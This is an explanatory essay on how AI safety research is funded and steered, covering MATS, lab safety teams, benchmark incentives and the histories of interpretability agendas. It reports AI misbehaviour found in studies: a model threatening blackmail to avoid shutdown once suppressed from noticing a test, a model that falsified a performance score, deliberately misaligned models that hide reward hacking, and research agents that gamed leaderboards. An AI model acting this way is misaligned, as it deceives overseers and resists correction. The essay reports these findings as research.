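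Kidd said that mentors had rated the median scholar 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing AI risk. Another reader objected that many of those mentors had themselves chosen to work at labs or closely with them. MATS rechecked the ratings and found that lab mentors had given their scholars an average of 7.3, compared with 8.0 from other mentors. Kidd thought this was probably both because lab mentors were stricter and because their scholars were less committed. The objector considered the second explanation much more likely.

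MATS still gives close attention to what employers want. In late 2025, it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to learn how to prepare people for jobs in the field. This probably helps scholars find work, but employers mostly hire for agendas they already have. Scholars can also bring ideas to companies. During an extension in 2024, MATS took scholars to DeepMind's London office, where they could pitch their own projects to its safety researchers.

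In autumn 2026, MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field. That gives scholars with unusual ideas another route, but they will need money when the programme ends. Kidd said in the 2024 discussion that many alumni who tried to start projects had serious trouble raising funds. Another commenter thought it should be reasonably easy to raise $300,000, enough to pay for three people and their computing for about nine months. Kidd thought the sum was rather low and asked why anyone would expect raising it to be easy. The reader who had objected to the ratings also blamed funders for the pull towards labs, because so much of their money had gone to the kind of research that labs can do.

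## What do safety teams at frontier labs work on?

Most alignment staff inside the companies seem to work on iterative alignment, mainly in the post-training teams that finish a model. But Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 full-time equivalents is very loose.

The estimate is very loose. Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, say they specialize in almost none of the field, and used only public information. The figure covers most of the industry, not just Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also depends on how much of post-training counts as alignment, since the same training can make a model both more useful and less likely to help with dangerous tasks. If 1,000 people worked in post-training, they would amount to 500 full-time equivalents if they spent half their time on alignment, but 100 if they spent a tenth.

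The estimate is also higher than the roughly 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies, so many of the people in it probably don't belong to what the companies would call a safety team.

### What the companies published up to 2024

Published papers give a different picture, probably because post-training staff mostly produce models rather than papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, counted the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released from January 2022 to July 2024. It included papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. It found 80 and put each in the single category that fitted best.

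| Topic | Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even when people struggle to judge the output | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out what a model computes by examining its insides | 19 |
| Robustness | Keep models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities | 9 |
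| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models seek power, and reduce it | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build models with a known fault, to test safety techniques on | 1 |
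| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model could do | 0 |

The first two topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. Not all 31 papers on human feedback are hill-climbing, though. The category includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make chatbots more helpful, but also debate, which was still too speculative to use in products. It also covers experiments in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Delaney and colleagues expected the companies to concentrate on the techniques closest to being usable.

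Delaney and colleagues also named three topics that might progress slowly without outside funding: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. The companies had published little on these topics, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect their incentives to do so to increase much. No company had published a paper on control, but it was not among the three, which implies that they expected the companies to take it up.

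### What has changed since

The 2024 count is now more than two years old, and at least two of its gaps have narrowed. Arb Research's 2025 review lists all three companies among the groups working on control. It also lists researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind under monitoring a model's written reasoning, which had no category of its own in the 2024 count.

Anthropic now uses model organisms as a working tool. In a July 2026 paper, its interpretability team used two models that colleagues had deliberately made misaligned. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. The other tried to get high scores from the reward models used in its training by exploiting their supposed biases, and hid this from users. Delaney and colleagues therefore seem to have underestimated at least one company's interest in the topic. However, these examples don't show how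 the overall shares have changed, and a topic can attract more researchers and still be a small part of a company's work.

### Basic science and release work

Some safety teams study how models work in general, while others prepare a particular model for release. That preparation includes testing the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons, and building defences against misuse. According to *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4.

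Release work is usually closer to hill-climbing, because a team has a model, a deadline and a set of scores to improve. But the first team to test for a new capability has nobody to copy, and basic science can be repetitive, as when a group applies a known interpretability method to another model.

Anthropic stood out for basic science in the 2024 count. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, although their table lists 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version of the study, which missed some papers because of faulty code. Anthropic's share was between 63% and 74%, depending on how many of the other two papers it wrote.

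Google DeepMind also has an interpretability team for language models, led by Neel Nanda. DeepMind had published more than the other two labs on how several AI systems interact, but Delaney and colleagues found no paper specifically about making those interactions safe.

The best evidence for OpenAI is a list of teams in Arb Research's review. It includes teams for alignment, interpretability, robustness and pretraining safety, as well as Preparedness and Model Policy, whose names suggest work closer to releases. The review found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI, only the personal views of one researcher, Boaz Barak. It also found no named successor to Superalignment, an earlier team that worked on aligning systems more capable than people.

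A company without a published agenda may still give its researchers a lot of freedom. The review quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that he very rarely gets to choose what anybody works on, because researchers decide for themselves. He was speaking of researchers in general, and a chief executive may not notice how much a team's managers decide.

This evidence isn't enough to rank the three companies by how much they explore. For Anthropic it is a count of papers, while for OpenAI it is mostly a list of team names, which doesn't show each team's size or output.

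### A lab project that opened a question

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce et al., July 2026), an interpretability paper, is a good test of the idea that labs only refine what already works. Its question comes from neuroscience. People can describe and reason about only a small part of what their brains process. Global workspace theory explains this with a shared channel of limited capacity. Information that enters the channel becomes available to many specialised processes at once, while the rest of the brain's activity stays unconscious. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether language models had developed something with the same function without being designed to.

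A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in one of these vectors would affect the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They then averaged the result over 1,000 passages of text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

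Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer vector for token t′, which is either the same token or a later one. E is the average. Averaging removes effects specific to one passage and leaves what a vector generally makes the model more likely to output. Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens and use the term "J-space" for the patterns it identifies.

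Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight, so the pattern was part of the reasoning and not just a by-product of it.

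They also removed the most active J-space patterns. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

In one artificial test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested.

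Gurnee and colleagues also tried to change a model's behaviour through the J-space. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it to do the tasks differently. On a test of whether a model admits it fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing 176 patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, which suggests the training worked mainly through those patterns.

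The method can directly name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its word lists make no sense to human readers. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that watching the J-space might not be enough to catch a misaligned model, because a well-practised behaviour might bypass it.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their essays as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, called the finding a landmark. They wanted stronger evidence that information enters the J-space suddenly and completely, as they believe it enters the brain's workspace. Four researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious accepted that models contain patterns of this kind but were not fully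 convinced that the patterns form a single system. Nanda was persuaded that models have some kind of working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it, but he expected many false alarms and doubted some of the finer details.

### Does the follower label fit?

The project's Jacobian lens refines the logit lens, an earlier way of reading words from a model's intermediate layers, and other researchers had already used averaged Jacobians for a related purpose. Some had also proposed building a global workspace into AI systems, and at least one group had connected global workspace theory with the middle layers of language models. Gurnee and colleagues added a way to find such a workspace in existing models, along with experiments that tested the effects of changing its contents.

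In Weisberg and Muldoon's terms, they changed the question and the background theory and improved the instrument, which put them on a new patch close to several old ones. This is consistent with the maverick rule, because mavericks move only one patch at a time. But an extractor in Thoma's model, working beside a known success, could have reached the same patch, so a single paper isn't enough to tell which rule they followed.

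It shows that a lab team can raise a new question, not just refine an existing answer. But one example can't show how often this happens, especially when it is a prominent paper, which is more likely than most to be unusual.

### What the project needed

Weisberg and Muldoon remarked that being a maverick would be very costly without a large budget of money, supplies and helpers. In alignment, the labs have most of the computing power and all of their own unreleased models. If the remark is right, labs can support mavericks more easily than independent researchers can.

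The global workspace paper had 16 authors, and Anthropic's training and inference teams helped them work on production models. They compared a finished model with its version from before post-training. They also had the two misaligned models and one model at several stages of its training, and they took 10,000 task prompts from the environments in which Anthropic trains its products. Another example comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model falsified a performance score while "manipulation" appeared in the lens. An independent researcher would not normally have access to any of this.

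The central method takes much less computation. For each passage of text, it needs one backward pass for every number in the model's vector. A backward pass is a calculation that traces an output back to the values that influenced it. With 1,000 passages and a hypothetical vector of 5,000 numbers, that is 5 million backward passes. But Gurnee and colleagues found that ten passages were enough to outperform the older lenses, which would cut the total to 50,000. Nanda thought this was feasible even for the largest models. He replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and wants to use the lens when auditing Google's Gemini models. Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

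An independent researcher could therefore probably have built the lens and run something like the spider experiment. But finding the idea is harder than repeating it, because someone replicating a result skips the failed attempts that came before it. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, so someone who tried the idea on a small model might have found nothing and given up.

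The labs' resources were essential for studying Claude's own training and for checking a model before its release, but they mattered much less for showing that a language model can have a workspace at all. The method borrowed heavily from earlier work, and much of the expense came from the models the team chose to study rather than from anything new in the approach.

### What the companies don't publish

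Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their safety research stays private. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for withholding it. Safety research can also make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors or foreign governments. A detailed account of a defence may help attackers defeat it. Sometimes researchers don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

These reasons apply to some topics more than others. Interpretability is fairly safe to publish, while some work on robustness is not, so a count of papers probably overstates interpretability's share. For example, if the companies published 80% of their interpretability projects and 40% of their robustness projects, the 19 interpretability papers would represent about 24 projects and the 10 robustness papers would represent 25.

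More of this work may be hidden from outsiders if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for use inside companies or governments. Twenty gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected a public release and six gave a qualified answer. The sample was small and partly came through personal contacts, and only seven of the interviewees worked at a frontier company at the time.

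The interviews were about models, not safety papers. But if a company doesn't release a model, outsiders can't repeat experiments on it, even when the company publishes the results.

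## How do incentives inside labs push research toward hill-climbing?

AI companies decide which of their safety projects can use their models and computing power. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three months, and its safety team has to show by then that the model is harder to jailbreak (trick into helping with harmful requests) than the last one. The team picks a test that gives a score, because whoever approves the release will want to compare the two models.

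Managers review the team's work every few weeks. One project has raised the score by four points, and another has found a strange behaviour that nobody can explain yet. Both need more computing power, and the managers give it to the first project, which then has more results to show at the next review. After a few reviews, most of the team is hill-climbing, although nobody decided that the company should stop exploring.

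Outsiders can't see these reviews, so this is a hypothesis about how the pressure works. But economists and organisation theorists have described similar steps in other kinds of organisation.

### Two projects and one review

An invented example shows how a review can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Project A refines a known method and yields 0.9 units of safety benefit a quarter, or 5.4 over six quarters. Project B tests an untried idea. It yields nothing until the end of the sixth quarter, when it has a 5% chance of yielding 200 units. Its expected value is 10 units, almost twice that of A.

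The company reviews both projects after two quarters. A has produced 1.8 units and B has produced 0, so the company cancels B and gives its computing power to A.

B would have produced 0 by the review whether or not it was going to work, so its 0 isn't evidence for or against the idea. The case for B is stronger at the review than at the start, because the remaining four quarters of A are worth 3.6 units, while finishing B is still worth 10.

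The manager who defends project B still takes a personal risk, since it has a 95% chance of failing. A company with 20 such projects would have a 64% chance of at least one success, but each manager would still probably fail.

A better review would look for signs that B's idea is wrong. Suppose a cheap experiment in the second quarter exposes half of the ideas that will fail and never rejects a good one. An idea that passes then has a 9.5% chance of success and is worth about 19 units. If an idea doesn't pass, the company can stop work on it four quarters early.

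All of this assumes the company knows that B has a 5% chance of success. B beats A only if that chance is above 2.7%, and few research managers could reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% one.

### Why organisations favour what they can measure

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), the organisation theorist James March argued that the rewards of exploration are less certain than those of exploitation, take longer to arrive and often go to a different part of the organisation. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so organisations that learn from experience tend to favour it.

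Skill adds to the effect, because each success with a known method makes people better at it and the next success more likely. A team that has spent three years on one training technique will probably get more from another month of it than from a first month on anything else. March warned that an organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never gives a better one a fair trial.

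He also simulated how an organisation and its staff learn from each other. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and the organisation has an official view, which starts out blank. In each round, people adopt the official view with some probability, while that view shifts towards the majority opinion among people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even on facts they all have wrong.

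The organisation learned more when people adopted its views slowly, because dissenters kept their own views long enough for it to learn from them. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Nobody had an obvious personal reason to be slow, though, because the fast learners gained most of the knowledge even though the slow learners contributed most of the improvement.

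When people conformed quickly, moderate staff turnover helped too. New recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but their beliefs were more varied. March noted that this benefit would shrink if the organisation hired people who already shared its views. Hiring safety staff from fellowships that company researchers supervise may have that effect.

Rewards also influence how each employee divides their time. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Their leading example is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics fear that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

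In their model, the value of a job to a worker is

αᵀμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

Here t lists the effort put into each task, μ(t) is the expected result on the employer's measures, α is the reward for each unit of measured results, and β is fixed pay. C(t) is the worker's cost of effort. The last term is the cost of risk, which grows with the worker's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the measures, Σ. A task that affects none of the measures appears only in C(t), so the worker gets no extra pay for effort spent on it.

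The harder a task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for tasks that compete with it for attention. A fixed wage can be best even when good measures exist for some of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A lab could make one team responsible for the jailbreak score and another for finding failures that no test covers yet.

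Promotion, credit for a release and access to computing power can direct lab researchers' attention toward benchmark scores much as a fee for each point would, even though they presumably earn salaries.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out when an untested method is worth trying at all. A worker has two periods and a conventional method that succeeds with a known probability, p₁. The new method has an expected probability of success, E[p₂], which is lower than p₁. If it succeeds once, the worker's estimate rises to E[p₂|S], which is higher than p₁. Trying the new method first, and going back to the old one if it fails, is worthwhile when

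E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(E[p₂|S] − p₁) / (1 + E[p₂|S] − p₁)

Suppose the old method works half the time, and one success would raise the estimate for the new method to 0.8. The threshold is about 0.38, so a new method with a 40% chance of success is worth trying. It would not be worth trying if there were only one period. With more periods, or a whole team that can use the discovery, even less promising methods become worthwhile.

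Ordinary performance pay discourages people from trying a new method because it punishes early failure, which is likely. Manso found that the best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays for long-term success. It also requires timely feedback and an employer who commits to it in advance. The threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes people towards familiar methods.

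*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* supports the main point with a laboratory experiment in which people explored more when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded later success. The HHMI results are also consistent with it, though the same doubts about selection apply. Manso also cites a 2010 study by Seru, which found that senior managers in conglomerates are more reluctant to invest in novel projects because headquarters might move their resources elsewhere. A safety team that could lose its computing power is in a similar position, though none of this evidence comes from AI companies.

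### Safety benchmarks as targets

A measurable target can mislead a review if the score rises for reasons unrelated to the team's work. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether this happens with safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. This capability score was the single combination of results that varied most between models, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results.

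They then compared each model's rank on capability with its rank on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
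| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting attempts to get harmful answers | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

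For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely.

A team whose target is a higher TruthfulQA score could therefore meet it by waiting for the company's next, more capable model. The higher score would count as progress in the review, and the company could advertise it as a safety improvement, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They blame public relations, grant applications, and a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

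A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful for comparing methods on the same model. The Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence is justified, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, but it may still distinguish good techniques from bad ones when the model stays the same. Ren and colleagues accept this, but they think researchers tend to abandon precautions like keeping the model the same once a benchmark becomes popular.

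Sycophancy is a better target in this respect. More capable models did worse on it, so a team that improves its score has probably done some work specific to safety, even if that work is hill-climbing.

Ren and colleagues conclude that measurement should replace alignment theory as the guide to safety research. But they left out transparency and several other areas because these had no well-established benchmarks. A company that followed their advice too strictly could neglect the same areas for the same reason.

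Later work suggests being cautious about the correlations themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that one score's correlation with MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. It also identifies a flaw in a common way of scoring R-Judge, which asks models to identify unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A judge that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five real models that could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

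*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked models similarly, while safety benchmarks that shared a label such as bias, refusal or safety detection often did not. The study does not attribute this to poor construction, since a concept like bias may have several distinct parts. But a team that improves its score on one bias benchmark may leave another kind of bias untouched, so whoever chooses the benchmark has a large influence on which kinds of bias get reduced.

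### OpenAI's Superalignment team

One way to protect exploratory research is to promise it resources in advance. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much more capable than people.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

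OpenAI had partly followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice by giving hard-to-measure work to a separate team. But the team still needed computing power that other teams wanted, and a separate job description couldn't protect its share. Manso's model also assumes that the employer keeps its promise.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company later had five times as much, keeping the pledge in full would have taken 4% of the total.

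Research incentives may not have been the main reason the team ended. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, and Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's priorities. The episode is still the clearest public case of a lab promising computing power to long-term safety research and, by several accounts, not delivering it.

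### AI agents and measured work

Automated research may increase the incentive to pursue measurable targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known failures of AI models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Chen did the work through the Anthropic Fellows Program.

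Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and spent about 30 minutes training a small open-weight model. It then posted the result to a shared leaderboard and started again, for up to 48 hours. For each benchmark b, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (optimum_b − baseline_b)

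A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7, when the maximum score is 1, has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't do well by mastering only one.

The agents reduced all ten failures but didn't eliminate them. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

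Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour for model use compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

Most of the agents' methods were conventional. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. Agents that tried a wider range of ideas didn't get higher scores. In a further test, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel. These matched or beat the usual methods on the target score, but in a separate behavioural audit one did much better and the other did worse.

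Chen and colleagues found that AI agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents reran an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In ten cases, agents made training data that copied a benchmark's format. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an earlier human case, in which a South Carolina teacher gave her students answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating.

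These results apply only to failures that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues write that without benchmarks, the agents "have nothing to hill-climb against". They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only over days of work and because feedback on capability is easier to get.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions with no score to optimize. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in tabular data. The agents had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for computing. The papers' authors graded one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

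The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical faults themselves. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests, much as the company in the invented example dropped Project B. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When other AI systems reviewed the work and found serious problems, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again.

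Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's organisers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A second attempt at the tabular question, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar weaknesses. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model and plan to try newer ones, so the gap between measured and open-ended work may not last.

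Suppose agents triple Project A's output. A then yields 16.2 units over six quarters, which is more than B's expected 10, so cancelling B is the right decision. But if A runs out of room to improve and can never yield more than 8 units in total, B is again the better choice.

Cheap agents could also leave people more time to explore. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents look for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. Building the first benchmark for a newly discovered failure is exploratory work. But managers might equally use the savings to run more agents on existing benchmarks.

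### When company pressure opens new questions

A demanding target can also make people explore. March describes earlier theories in which an organisation searches harder when the best option it knows falls short of its target. If every familiar defence fails a few weeks before a release, the safety team has a strong reason to try something else. Customers can add to the pressure, because a business is unlikely to let an AI agent read its email if someone can take control of the agent by hiding an instruction in a message.

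Lab researchers also see some failures before anyone else. Chen and colleagues note that certain failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker ones to justify a test. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during Anthropic's audit, the company's researchers had a real case to explain before the model was public. But the pressure to explain such cases mostly leads to questions about present models, and gives a company much less reason to study a failure that may appear only in far more capable ones.

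Competition can favour risky projects too. March compared an organisation with rivals that all perform equally well on average. Against one rival, only average performance affects its chance of coming first. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, because the winner will probably need an exceptionally good result. A lab that wants to make the next breakthrough in alignment might therefore gain from a few risky projects. But variability hurts an organisation that mainly wants to avoid coming last, so a company most worried about being the one with a scandal has good reason to prefer reliable refinement.

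Refinement may also be the right choice when time is short. Project B produces nothing before the end of the sixth quarter, so if dangerous systems will arrive after four quarters, only A yields anything in time to help, at 3.6 units. Someone who expects those systems in ten years can accept the same figures and still choose B. People who disagree about how much time is left will therefore disagree about whether a lab's hill-climbing is a mistake.

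Some refinements are worth more than others. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will remain as models become more capable. In their 2024 data, jailbreaks were one such problem, because more capable models tended to be slightly worse at resisting them. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, rose with capability.

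## Where did alignment agendas start, and who took them up?

The histories of five alignment agendas only partly fit the common view that outsiders discover approaches and labs scale them up. One agenda began inside a lab, two began outside and had company researchers working on them within a year, and two have stayed mostly outside.

Three of the five are famous, and looking only at famous ideas overstates how often labs adopt outsiders' ideas. A fairer test starts from a list of agendas made before anyone knew how they would turn out. Arb Research's annual reviews allow a rough version of this test.

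### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition, in which the model stores each concept as a direction in its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. The directions overlap when the concepts rarely occur together, so the model can store more concepts than it has neurons.

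Chris Olah and colleagues discussed superposition at OpenAI in 2020. Elhage, Hume, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training a tiny network to represent five features with two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

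They also suggested ways to undo superposition, one of which was to search for a larger set of directions than the model has neurons. Three researchers at Conjecture, a London start-up, tried this within months. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, which they tested on artificial data where they already knew the true features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations x as a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from the list. Training minimises

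‖x − x̂‖² + s Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and s sets the penalty for using many features at once.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to small open language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Hoagy Cunningham had worked on the research through MATS, Logan Riggs had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Robert Huben had one from Open Philanthropy. Sharkey, who had by then left Conjecture for the non-profit Apollo Research, was also an author. OpenAI supplied credits for the model that graded how understandable the features were.

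About three weeks later, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton, Batson and colleagues, 2023), which split 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features. A study that detailed takes longer than three weeks, so the two groups must have been working in parallel. Anthropic had already named the general strategy in 2022, and the mathematics came from neuroscience research of the 1990s. A group that included Yann LeCun had applied a similar technique to language models in 2021. Anthropic would almost certainly have reached its result without the outsiders, though they may have made Anthropic more confident that the method would work.

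The next steps needed a lab's resources. In May 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, although about 65% of those features never activated in a large sample of text. Cunningham, who had joined the company, was a co-author. A few weeks later, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. The features missed a good deal of the information in GPT-4's activations, because when researchers replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

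Google DeepMind also invested heavily and released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. In March 2025 its interpretability team announced that it was giving the method lower priority. The team had tested whether autoencoder features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the activations, worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

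A lab team that had helped to scale this approach found that it did badly on a practical task, and was among the first to pull back publicly. Others continued. Arb Research lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the wider name for this agenda, in the year to November 2025. It estimates that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on it and describes the funders as "everyone, roughly". The lab team's decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply keep improving whichever approach they are already using.

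In this history, a lab raised the question first, and the outsiders behaved more like Thoma's extractors, who look for untried approaches close to a known success. The labs then did most of the exploitation, but a fellowship project also changed what they were scaling. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) studied transcoders, which imitate what a layer of the model computes instead of just reconstructing its activations. Two of the three were doctoral students who did the work through MATS. Anthropic extended transcoders across several layers for its 2025 work on circuit tracing, which follows a model's reasoning from one feature to the next.

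### Activation steering

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations while it runs, without further training. Its best-known version came out of shard theory, a proposal by Alex Turner and Quintin Pope that a trained agent's goals are a collection of separate influences, each active in certain situations. Turner and a group of MATS scholars looked for such influences in a small network that guided a mouse through a maze to cheese. Subtracting one pattern from the network's activations made the mouse largely ignore the cheese.

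In May 2023 the group tried the same trick on GPT-2 XL, a language model that was already four years old. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The method, which Turner, Thiergart, Leech and colleagues (2023) later wrote up as *Activation Addition*, needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher records the activations for each, h₊ and h₋, and adds the difference to the activations h for a new prompt:

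h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here c sets the strength of the effect. In one test, a vector for weddings raised the share of the model's continuations mentioning weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

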